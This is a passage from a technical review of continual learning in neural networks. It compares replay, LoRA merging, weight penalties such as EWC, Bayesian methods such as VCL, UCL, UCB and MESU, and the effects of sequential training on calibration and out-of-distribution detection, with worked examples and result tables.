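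The weight penalty was SI, and the output penalty was LwF, which compares the model's outputs on new inputs with those of the previous model. The LoRA rule was either to keep training one pair of small matrices or to add the pair to the full weights after each task and start a new one, which the paper calls merged LoRA. The experiments covered all 16 combinations, with three seeds each.

After the last task, plain fine-tuning with one shared LoRA retained an average of 1.2% of the answers, the best single method on each dataset retained 8.1%, and all four methods together retained 34.9%. The model learned almost every new set perfectly with nearly all the methods, so the differences come from forgetting. The table shows how many percentage points each method added, averaged over the eight combinations of the other three.

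| Part | Random codes | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated replay | +9.5 | +18.5 | +19.3 |
| Merged LoRA | +5.9 | +14.9 | +20.5 |
| Output penalty | +5.7 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Weight penalty (SI) | +0.3 | +5.8 | +6.3 |

Generated replay and merged LoRA also reinforce each other. On the real questions, their separate gains over plain fine-tuning add up to 13.9 points, but together they gained 46.9. Averaged over the three datasets, the pair retained about 32.4%, and the two penalties added only about 2.5 points. On the real questions, replay, merged LoRA and SI retained 54.8%, and adding the output penalty lowered this to about 44%. Generated replay already trains the model to match its predecessor's predictions, so the output penalty may add little except resistance to new learning.

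The result for SI is probably too low. Merged LoRA starts each task with new small matrices, but SI's importance values stay attached to the same rows and columns, so they protect entries that now have a different role. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is why SI and merged LoRA worked against each other on the random codes. EWC-LoRA, which they did not test, avoids the mismatch by measuring importance on the full weight matrix. They also tried only one strength of SI, compared with four settings for replay and two for the output penalty.

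These settings came from running 90 versions on the same 100 tasks in another order, which a real learner could not do. A shorter search might have been enough, because the ranking of the methods after ten tasks correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with their ranking after a hundred.

Giving each task its own adapter did not prevent forgetting. O-LoRA stores an adapter for every task and adds them together at test time, so it needs no task label, but its storage grows with every task. On its own, it retained 1.8% of the random codes, compared with 1.7% for merged LoRA alone.

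Even the best combinations only delay forgetting. Recall of a set of random codes fell to half its original level after 19 further tasks, and recall of the real questions did so after 32 to 44. With every method, the model also lost a substantial part of its ability in mathematics and general knowledge. O-LoRA preserved much more of this ability than merged LoRA after training on the two natural-language datasets, which is a reason to accept its growing storage when general ability matters more than recall.

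### Which conditions favour which method

When old examples are available, replay is the best starting point, and it needs few of them. With 1,024 stored radar signals (about 19 per class, 4 MB), reservoir replay scored 54.6% with the task known and 25.3% in class-incremental learning, compared with 52.8% and 4.5% for LwF. The first difference is within the variation between runs, but the second is far outside it. In both settings, it is worth adding a term that matches the old model's outputs on the stored examples.

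Penalties are most competitive when no old examples are available but the task is known. LwF does better than EWC when the new inputs resemble the old ones and there is time for several passes, while EWC suits cases where old tasks must lose as little performance as possible. If storage can grow, there may be no need for either method. On Omniglot, separate networks did far better than online EWC but used about 13 times the storage.

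Without old examples or task labels, training from scratch with a penalty fails in almost every class-incremental test here, with EWC-DR the main exception. A pretrained network with a penalty, an adapter or frozen features is a much better choice in this setting. For a language model, the strongest evidence favours generated replay with merged LoRA updates.

A network could also predict the task from the input. In the radar study, reservoir replay scored 26 points higher when it was told the task, and Rabie and colleagues suggest that a network able to infer the task could recover part of that gain. An accurate task predictor would also make masks and separate adapters usable without a label, but it would have to learn to tell tasks apart without ever seeing their data together.

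## Networks that keep a distribution over their weights

EWC finds one good setting of a network's weights and then estimates how far each weight could have moved without harm. A Bayesian neural network learns that range during training. Usually, each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, which together describe a bell curve of plausible values. When the network is trained on new data, Bayes' rule gives a penalty for moving away from that bell curve. This penalty needs no separate measurement of importance and, in theory, its strength needs no tuning.

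### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian network makes a prediction by drawing a random value for every weight from its bell curve and computing the output. It repeats this $S$ times and averages the results:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta^{(s)})$$

Suppose again that a network's single weight is the logit for the correct one of two classes. If the weight is exactly 5, the network gives that class a probability of 99.3%. If the weight is instead drawn from a distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, some draws are negative, and the average probability falls to about 82%.

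The individual draws also help to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a digit so badly written that people disagree about it, and collecting more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, which leaves many settings of the weights plausible. Henning and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can express only aleatoric uncertainty.

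If every draw of the weights gives two classes 50% each, the uncertainty comes entirely from noise in the data. If half the draws give 99% to one class and the other half give 99% to the other, the average is again 50%, but the draws disagree, and more data could resolve the disagreement. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, out of a possible 0.69.

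A Bayesian neural network differs from a network trained to do Bayesian inference. In amortised Bayesian inference, a network trains on many simulated datasets and can then estimate, in a single pass, which settings of a scientific model fit a new dataset. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies continual learning to such networks.

### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

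Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, start from the same rule as EWC: the posterior after the old tasks is the prior for the new one. Suppose the network's distribution over its weights after task $t-1$ is $q_{t-1}$. Bayes' rule gives the ideal next distribution as $q_{t-1}(\theta)\,p(D_t \mid \theta)/Z_t$, where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This has no simple formula for a neural network. Variational continual learning (VCL) therefore looks for the closest distribution that consists of one independent bell curve per weight, by minimising

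$$\mathrm{KL}\!\left(q \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z_t}\, q_{t-1}(\theta)\, p(D_t \mid \theta)\right) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\theta) - \log q_{t-1}(\theta) - \log p(D_t \mid \theta)\big] + \log Z_t$$

The first two terms inside the average are the KL divergence between $q$ and $q_{t-1}$. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, which leaves the loss

$$L_t(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(D_t \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

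The first part is the ordinary loss on the new data, averaged over draws of the weights. The second part is the penalty, which uses a whole distribution as its anchor. For the first task, this anchor is $q_0$, a fixed Gaussian prior. Training draws each weight as $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, so gradient descent can adjust both $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

### The penalty for one weight

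For a single weight with a Gaussian distribution, the KL term has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(\mu_t - \mu_{t-1})^2}{\sigma_{t-1}^2} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_{t-1}^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}\right]$$

The shift in the mean is squared and divided by the old variance. A weight is therefore hard to move if the old data left little uncertainty about it, while an uncertain weight moves almost freely. If the variance stays the same, the other terms cancel, and a shift of 0.1 gives the following penalties.

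| Old standard deviation | Cost of shifting the mean by 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.005 |

The remaining terms discourage changes in the standard deviation. Halving it adds 0.32 to the penalty and doubling it adds 0.81, so the penalty is larger for a loss of certainty than for a gain.

The standard deviations shrink because the averaged loss punishes random variation in weights that matter. If the loss on the current task has curvature $H$ along a weight, random draws with variance $\sigma^2$ raise the average loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}H\sigma^2$. Adding the KL term and setting the slope with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

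$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{t-1}^2} + H$$

In the earlier example, task A's loss had curvatures of 100 and 1 along its two weights. Starting from a prior with variance 1, VCL would end task A with stiffnesses of 101 and 2, which are EWC's importances plus 1 from the prior. The two methods therefore give nearly the same result on an exactly quadratic loss. On a real loss they differ, because VCL averages the curvature over the whole bell curve, whereas EWC measures it at a single point. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had blamed this single-point measurement for EWC leaving some weights free to change when the old task needed them.

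VCL shares the other weakness of a diagonal penalty, which is that it penalises weight changes that cancel each other out. If the old loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$, the closest pair of independent bell curves has a stiffness of 2 for each weight, ignoring the prior. The move $(1, -1)$ leaves the old loss unchanged, but its penalty is 2, as in EWC.

*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* multiplies the KL term by an adjustable factor $\beta$ and obtains both VCL and online EWC as special cases. The stiffness after a task becomes $1/\sigma_{t-1}^2 + H/\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, each bell curve narrows to a point, but the next penalty is $\beta$ times the stiffness, and this product tends to $H$. The result is EWC's penalty, with the curvature measured at one point. The combined method did significantly better, so VCL may also benefit from a penalty strength even though its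 derivation has none. The paper also adds small task-specific layers, because variational training tends to switch off more of the network than it should.

### How well VCL worked

Nguyen and colleagues tested VCL on ten pixel shufflings of MNIST. VCL reached an average accuracy of 90%, compared with 86% for Synaptic Intelligence (SI) and 84% for EWC, although they had searched widely for the best penalty strengths for those two methods. Later comparisons found a smaller advantage or none.

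| Study | VCL | EWC | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 100 units per hidden layer | 90% | 84% | 86% |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, about the same size | 88.8% | 88.2% | 86.0% |
| Ahn and colleagues, 400 units per hidden layer | 91.3% | 91.8% | 91.1% |

The second row comes from *Uncertainty-guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2019), which took its EWC and SI figures from an earlier paper. The third comes from *Uncertainty-based Continual Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Ahn, Cha and colleagues, 2019). EWC's result varies much more than VCL's, so much of the original gap probably comes from how each group implemented EWC. Results on Split MNIST suggest the same. Nguyen and colleagues measured 63.1% for EWC and 97.0% for VCL, while Ebrahimi and colleagues measured 95.8% and 98.2%.

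VCL also worked on networks that generate images. Nguyen and colleagues trained such a network on one digit at a time. Without protection against forgetting, it could soon generate only the latest digit, but with VCL or SI it could still generate the earlier ones.

Nguyen and colleagues added a coreset, a small set of stored examples from each task, to limit the errors that build up over repeated approximations. The method keeps these examples out of the distribution passed from task to task. Just before testing, it updates a temporary copy of that distribution on the coreset. This way, no example counts twice (*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, 2025). With 200 examples per shuffling, accuracy rose from 90% to 93%, and with 5,000 it reached 95.5%.

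### UCL: one uncertainty per unit

VCL has to store four numbers per weight while it trains: the current and previous mean and standard deviation. Uncertainty-regularised continual learning (UCL), developed by Ahn and colleagues, reduces this by giving all the weights that feed into one hidden unit the same standard deviation. It stores the current and previous mean of each weight and only a few extra numbers per unit.

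A change to a weight can harm an important unit in two ways. If the weight leads into the unit, the unit starts to compute something else. If it leads out, later layers stop using the unit's output correctly. UCL therefore makes a weight stiff when the unit at either end is certain. For a weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Lambda_{ij}^2(\mu_{t,ij} - \mu_{t-1,ij})^2, \qquad \Lambda_{ij} = \max\left\{\frac{\sigma_{\text{init}}}{\sigma_i}, \frac{\sigma_{\text{init}}}{\sigma_j}\right\}$$

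where $\sigma_{\text{init}}$ is the standard deviation at the start of training. With $\sigma_{\text{init}} = 0.06$, a weight between a unit at 0.02 and one at 0.12 has $\Lambda = 3$, so its penalty is nine times that of a weight between two units still at 0.06.

UCL adds a penalty proportional to the absolute change in each weight's mean, scaled by $(\mu_{t-1}/\sigma_{t-1})^2$. The slope of this penalty does not shrink to zero near the old value, so a large and certain weight stays exactly where it was unless the new task's gradient is large enough to move it.

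UCL adds another term that makes units less certain over time, because otherwise certainty only accumulates and the network runs out of free weights. The term increases a small standard deviation by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ with each task if the new data do not constrain it. In an experiment without this term, the network kept its first two tasks better than full UCL did, but accuracy dropped sharply from the third task on.

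On ten pixel-shuffled versions of MNIST, UCL reached 94.5% accuracy, about three points above EWC, SI and VCL. On the 50 alphabets of Omniglot, with a separate output layer for each, it reached 83.9%, compared with 74.2% for SI and 68.1% for EWC. On CIFAR-100, it led both by only about three points. It also beat EWC when one network learned eight simulated robot control tasks in a row. UCL samples the weights once per training step, while VCL sampled them ten times in these tests, and Ahn and colleagues say this saving made reinforcement learning feasible.

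### UCB: smaller steps for certain weights

Ebrahimi and colleagues drop the anchor altogether. In their method, uncertainty-guided continual Bayesian neural networks (UCB), the standard deviation of each weight scales the learning rate of its mean after each task:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \alpha\,\sigma_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_i}$$

In UCB, a weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than one with a standard deviation of 1. The loss still contains a KL term, but it compares the weights with the same fixed prior, centred on zero, in every task. UCB never uses the posterior from one task as the prior for the next, so the old data affect training only through the step sizes.

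This saves memory, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a penalty. Nothing pulls a weight back once it has moved, so even a weight with low uncertainty will eventually move as far as the new task pushes it, if the push stays in one direction. The protection therefore depends on stopping training soon enough, as with the resistor circuits that forgot more the longer they trained.

On a sequence of eight image datasets, each with its own output layer, UCB reached 84.0% accuracy, almost matching the 84.1% from joint training.

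| Method | Ten shufflings of MNIST, larger network | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 alternating | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, no protection | 90.0% | 68.9% | 43.1% |
| EWC | – | 72.5% | 50.7% |
| Hard attention to the task (HAT) | 97.3% | 78.3% | 81.6% |
| UCB | 97.4% | 79.4% | 84.0% |
| Joint training of the Bayesian network | 98.1% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

A variant, UCB-P, freezes weights. It ranks them by $|\mu|/\sigma$, which is high for weights that are both large and certain, sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero so that later tasks can reuse them, and saves a mask for each task. It scored between 0.2 and 3.7 points below UCB in these three tests, and like other methods that use masks, it needs a task label.

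### Metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty

If the distribution over the weights is updated by Bayes' rule with evidence from every batch of data, the weights' standard deviations shrink towards zero and the network can learn nothing new. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues call this catastrophic remembering in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025). Their method, metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty (MESU), aims for the posterior given only the last $N$ batches. Metaplasticity is a neuroscience term for changes in how easily a synapse strengthens or weakens.

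Removing an old batch from a posterior would require having that batch. Bonnet and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all the batches in the window contributed equally, so that dropping one means removing $1/N$ of the accumulated evidence. With $C$ as the loss on the current batch, averaged over draws, the resulting updates are

$$\Delta\mu = -\sigma^2 \frac{\partial C}{\partial \mu} - \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \cdot \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{prior}}}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}$$

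$$\Delta\sigma = -\frac{\sigma^2}{2} \frac{\partial C}{\partial \sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{2N}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}\right)$$

The variance takes the place of the learning rate. The second term in each line pulls the weight back towards its original prior, and this is how the network forgets. If the loss has curvature $H$ per batch, the variance settles at

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{NH + 1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}$$

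With $H = 1$, a prior variance of 1 and $N = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation stops shrinking at about 0.01. Without forgetting, it would fall to 0.001 after a million batches and keep falling.

Removing $1/N$ of all the evidence at each step multiplies every earlier contribution by $1 - 1/N$, so old evidence fades gradually instead of dropping out of a sharp window. Online EWC applies the same kind of fading with its factor $\gamma$. MESU in effect fades importances after every batch instead of every task, so it needs no signal that the task has changed.

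Bonnet and colleagues trained a small network, with 50 hidden units, on 200 shuffled versions of MNIST. MESU averaged 91.4% accuracy on the recent tasks within its memory window, compared with 88.5% for online EWC and 87.0% for SI, both of which were told where each task began. A Bayesian method without a forgetting mechanism could still learn, but its accuracy on each new task was only about 70% by the end.

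In another test, a network learned CIFAR-10 and then ten groups of classes from CIFAR-100, with separate outputs for each task. MESU beat EWC and SI on all but three of the eleven tasks. When the experimenters cut each task into 16 pieces and interleaved them, MESU largely kept its accuracy. EWC and SI lost much of theirs, because the boundaries at which they store importances no longer separated different tasks. The clearest practical advantage of keeping a distribution is that importance is always up to date, so there is no need to choose when to measure it.

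EWC and the four Bayesian methods differ in what they have to store while training.

| Method | Stored numbers | What protects old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Three per weight | Distance from old weights |
| VCL | Four per weight | KL divergence from the old distribution |
| UCL | Two per weight, plus a few per unit | Distance from old means |
| UCB | Two per weight | Smaller steps |
| MESU | Two per weight | Smaller steps, with fading |

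Bayesian methods also need several draws of the weights for each averaged prediction, which Bonnet and colleagues list as a limitation for very large networks.

### Separate outputs and stored examples

Most of these results come from tests in which the network is given the task's identity or has a separate output layer for each task. Farquhar and Gal (2018) argue in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* that such tests hide forgetting, because the network never has to distinguish between classes from different tasks.

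*A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) tests variational continual learning (VCL) on Split MNIST with one output layer for all ten digits. Without stored examples, VCL recognised only the latest pair of digits, as did elastic weight consolidation (EWC). VCL did much better with 40 stored examples per task, but a version that kept those examples and reset the prior to its starting point before each task performed exactly as well. The distribution carried over from earlier tasks therefore contributed nothing on this benchmark. A Bayesian network that trained on generated images of the old digits, with no carried-over posterior, was nearly perfect.

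All the methods succeeded again when the test identified each digit's pair, even if training had used a single output layer. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that success in this easier setting doesn't require the correct posterior for all the data, because the network is in effect learning several functions that share weights.

Farquhar and Gal also criticise the shuffled-pixel test. Images shuffled in a new way look like nothing the network has seen, so it starts out unsure of its answers. Real new situations resemble old ones and lead to confident mistakes. Still, the carried-over distribution did help on this test, where VCL did well and stored examples with a reset prior did not. VCL therefore seems to have the same limit as other weight penalties in class-incremental learning.

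UCB, an apparent exception, must have been tested in a set-up that was easier in some way, so its scores are not comparable with other class-incremental scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues report 98.7% for UCB on Split MNIST with one output layer and no task label, but they also report 98.1% for a Bayesian network with no protection against forgetting. An unprotected network scored 19.9% in van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias's class-incremental test. Perhaps training on a new task in the UCB test never pushed down the outputs for old classes. UCB does reduce forgetting, since it scored 76.8% on the eight datasets, against 47.6% without protection.

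One test of MESU avoids most of these objections. The network sorted photographs of animals into five families, such as felines, and each of four tasks introduced a new species from each family. The tasks resembled each other, shared their outputs and had no task labels. After three tasks, the network was still 93% accurate on the first, compared with 72% for a non-Bayesian network trained in the ordinary way. Bonnet and colleagues did not include EWC or any other penalty in this comparison, so the gain may not need a Bayesian network.

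### Near-exact inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Exact Bayesian updates on one task after another give the same posterior as training on all the tasks together, so Bayes' rule cannot be why VCL forgets. If the network can learn all the tasks jointly, a good enough approximation to that posterior should prevent forgetting. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tested whether a much better approximation than VCL's would be enough.

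The experiment used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a posterior by simulating a ball that rolls over the loss landscape. Given enough time, the samples come from the true posterior, whatever its shape. The method is far too slow for large networks, so the network had only ten hidden units and the data were points on a plane. In each of five tasks, the network had to separate circles from squares, and each new task extended the boundary further to the right. The procedure for each task had three steps.

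1. Sample weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.
2. Fit a mixture of several bell curves to the samples, so that the result is a formula.
3. Use the mixture as the prior for sampling on the next task.

The same network reached 100% accuracy when it learned all five tasks together, so a suitable posterior existed. When it learned them in sequence, it forgot earlier tasks and did little better than VCL with a single output layer, and clearly worse than VCL with a separate output layer for each task.

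Kessler and colleagues checked that the sampling had converged and that the mixture predicted the current task as well as the original samples did. They blame the second step, fitting the mixture, because the mixture assigns too little probability to weights that the next task needs. This is plausible because the weights that solve both tasks may be a tiny fraction of those that solve the first. If only one in a million of the first task's good settings also solves the second, a few thousand samples will probably include none of them, and the fitted prior will rule them out. Formulas more flexible than a mixture proved too unstable to use.

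Only the first task had an exact prior, so this was not a test of exact inference. It shows that computing a posterior is easier than storing it. A penalty has to store the old data's implications in some compact form, and here a form much richer than EWC's or VCL's was still inadequate for a tiny network. This weakens the idea that better approximations of the posterior over weights will make penalties work without task labels. However, two similar toy problems with similar results can't rule it out for large networks, where many more weight settings solve every task.

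Kessler and colleagues also give a case in which exact inference fails. They fit a model with a single parameter to observations that centre on −1 in the first task and on 1 in the second. With 110 observations from each task, the exact posterior ends near 0, which fits neither. With 20 from the first and 200 from the second, it ends near 0.82, which fits the first task worse. Joint training would give the same results, so the failure comes from using a model that cannot represent both tasks. Bayes' rule guarantees only the compromise that the model allows, and nobody can check in advance whether a model will suit future tasks.

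### Distributions over something smaller than the weights

Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to pass on posteriors over weights from one task to the next. Their alternative, prototypical Bayesian continual learning (ProtoCL), uses an ordinary network to turn each image into a short list of numbers and describes each class by a bell curve around an average list, its prototype. Bayes' rule gives an exact formula for updating a prototype, and learning a new class doesn't change the other prototypes. But the network that produces the lists still changes, so ProtoCL trains on 200 stored examples from each earlier task.

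The table gives class-incremental accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Method | Stored examples per task | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | 0 | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| VCL with coreset | 200 | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Sequential function-space inference | 200 | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| ProtoCL | 200 | 93.7% | 82.7% |

The function-space method, which compares distributions over outputs instead of weights, performs nearly as well as ProtoCL but took over a hundred times as long to train on Split CIFAR-10. The comparison includes only Bayesian methods, so it does not show how well plain replay of the same 200 examples would have done. Farquhar and Gal's experiment with a reset prior gives reason to suspect that it would have done well.

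Henning and colleagues keep distributions over weights but give each task its own. A single shared posterior has to find weights that suit every task at once, and separate posteriors do not. To avoid storing them all, they train a second network, a hypernetwork, which receives a short code for a task and outputs the means and standard deviations of the main network's weights for that task. Forgetting can now happen only in the hypernetwork, and an output penalty prevents it:

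$$\beta \sum_{t' < t} \lVert f_{\text{old}}(e_{t'}) - f_{\text{new}}(e_{t'}) \rVert^2$$

Here $e_{t'}$ is the code for an earlier task, and $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the hypernetwork before and during the new training. Output penalties usually work poorly because the old inputs are gone, but in this case the old inputs are a few short codes, which take almost no space to store. The method forgot virtually nothing while using fewer parameters than the main network in the image experiments.

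When a test image has no task label, the system uses the code that gives the least uncertain predictions. Most of the remaining errors come from this choice. EWC also improved greatly when given a few task-specific parameters and the same selection rule, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from identifying the task an input belongs to. That depends on whether the network's uncertainty is high on inputs from the wrong task.

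## Whether confidence estimates survive retraining

Henning and colleagues' hypernetwork picks the task whose weights give the least uncertain predictions, so it works only if the network's uncertainty stays meaningful as training continues. Other uses also depend on confidence. A clinic might refer a scan to a doctor if the network is unsure, and a robot might stop when it meets an unknown kind of object. Most continual learning experiments report only accuracy, but a network can keep its accuracy on an old task while its confidence on that task becomes misleading.

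### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

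$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here is an invented example with 100 predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.135$, or 13.5%. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. This model is right 68% of the time, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 68%, its ECE would be zero. But the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

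### Calibration after a sequence of tasks

*Calibration of Continual Learning Models* (Li, Piccoli and colleagues, 2024) measured ECE after training without protection against forgetting, with replay, and with DER++, the version of Dark Experience Replay that stores old logits and labels. The datasets were Split MNIST, CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, satellite photographs of land (EuroSAT), and frames from five Atari games, where the network predicted an expert program's move. Each cell gives final accuracy, then ECE, in percent.

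| Training | Split MNIST | CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.9 / 70.3 | 7.9 / 72.4 | 19.8 / 76.6 | 20.6 / 34.6 |
| Replay | 91.0 / 3.8 | 40.4 / 38.4 | 80.6 / 11.1 | 29.3 / 48.9 |
| DER++ | 92.7 / 2.0 | 35.2 / 36.5 | 77.4 / 11.3 | 32.4 / 12.5 |
| Joint training | 93.0 / 4.5 | 64.4 / 14.6 | 91.5 / 4.5 | 55.1 / 2.2 |

The unprotected network on Split MNIST had forgotten four of the five pairs of digits, yet its average confidence was still about 90%, assuming it was overconfident in every confidence bin. Replay and DER++ greatly reduced the calibration error on the first three benchmarks, but on CIFAR-100 it remained more than twice that of joint training. On Atari, DER++ was far better calibrated than replay at a similar accuracy, which fits Buzzega and colleagues' finding that matching old logits improves calibration. On CIFAR-100, the difference between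 the two methods was smaller than the variation between runs.

Li and colleagues then tried five ways to correct the network's confidence estimates. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, fitted on held-out data. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling recomputes all the logits with a full matrix. Entropy regularisation rewards less peaked predictions during training. Replayed calibration, their own proposal, fits any of the scaling methods on held-out examples from earlier tasks as well as the latest one. Their tests included DER++ on CIFAR-100.

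| Repair | Accuracy, latest task's data only | ECE, latest task's data only | Accuracy, replayed calibration | ECE, replayed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Entropy regularisation | 37.4 | 38.7 | – | – |
| Temperature scaling | 32.8 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 27.5 |
| Vector scaling | 23.3 | 34.6 | 34.3 | 9.6 |
| Matrix scaling | 19.0 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 8.5 |

Recalibrating on the latest task alone did little to improve calibration on earlier tasks. With stored examples from earlier tasks, vector and matrix scaling can also correct the balance between old and new classes, which a single temperature cannot do. Used this way, they are partly a form of replay. On Split MNIST, matrix scaling with stored examples raised accuracy from 19.9% to 37.8% even for a network trained without protection against forgetting.

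A model with a lower ECE can also be less accurate. For plain replay on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling with stored examples cut ECE from 38.4% to 14.6% and reduced accuracy from 40.4% to 15.3%. Dividing the logits by one number does not change which class is most likely, but Li and colleagues left the fitted temperature in place while the network trained on the next task, and this changed what it learned.

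They did not test weight penalties. In class-incremental learning, EWC usually performs about the same as training without protection, so its calibration error would probably be close to the value in the top row of the first table.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A calibrated model can still fail on an input of a kind it has never seen. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection gives each input a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. A common score is the energy, here with the sign that makes higher mean more familiar:

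$$E(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The energy is usually close to the largest logit.

The standard measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar images score 9, 6 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 5 and 3. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

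### Keeping accuracy and losing detection

*TOOD* (ElAraby, Nashed and Paull, 2026) measures out-of-distribution (OOD) forgetting, the fall in a task's AUROC from when the network learns the task to the end of the sequence. In one run, a network learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks with iCaRL, a replay method. Its accuracy on the first task stayed high, but the AUROC for that task's images fell by 35 points. The average energy of those images dropped from about 18 to 6, while that of unfamiliar images stayed between 6 and 8.

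The contrast is less surprising if they used iCaRL in its usual form, which classifies an image by comparing its features with stored class averages. The energy is computed from the logits, which can drift without affecting accuracy because this form of iCaRL doesn't use them to classify.

One study compared forgetting with feature drift, the change in a network's internal representation of old inputs, across methods. Drift correlated strongly with lost accuracy (r = 0.88) but not clearly with lost detection (r = 0.37, p = 0.27), and the study concludes that the two losses have different causes. The second correlation is very uncertain, though. Its p-value implies a sample of about 11 methods, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

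They describe two mechanisms. In the first, the confidence gap, old-class logits shrink relative to those of the newest classes. Suppose the logits for an old image are 12 and 4 after the first task, and a later network gives 6, 2 and, for a new class, 1. The predicted class stays the same, and its probability falls only from 99.97% to 97.6%. But the energy falls from 12 to 6, so an unfamiliar image with an energy of 7 now scores as more familiar than the old image.

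The other mechanism is manifold crowding, in which new classes fill the empty feature space where unfamiliar inputs used to lie. This affects detectors that measure how far an input's features are from those of known classes. In the CIFAR-10 run, the median distance from an unfamiliar image to its nearest familiar neighbour fell from 2.20 to 1.59, although the old features had barely moved. Some crowding may be unavoidable, since new classes must occupy part of the feature space.

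### Recentring the scores

Rescaling all the energies in the same way cannot improve the AUROC, because it leaves their order unchanged. ElAraby and colleagues instead group the logits by the task that introduced each class and compute a separate energy for each group. They run stored examples of each task through the current network to find the typical energy for that task's group, then shift the groups' energies so that these typical values match. An input's score is based on its highest shifted energy, so the method needs neither retraining nor a task label.

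If stored images have a typical energy of 6 in the old group and 15 in the new one, the method adds 9 to every old-group energy.

| Image | Old-group energy | New-group energy | Highest before the shift | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old class | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Unfamiliar | 4 | 8 | 8 | 13 |

The order is now correct. It would still be wrong if the unfamiliar image had an old-group energy of 7, because the shift would raise that to 16. Recentring can recover a separation only if the logits still contain it.

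A toy experiment with clusters of points confirmed this limit. Recentring recovered up to 5.1 points of AUROC when the output layer grew but the clusters stayed apart. When the clusters overlapped, detection fell to chance level and recentring did not improve it.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with the energy score, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the average over all stages of training. BiC and WA are replay methods that also correct the output layer's bias towards new classes.

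| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 80.9 | 65.9 | 66.5 |
| WA | 80.2 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| BiC | 77.5 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| DER | 72.7 | 61.2 | 69.3 |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | 67.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

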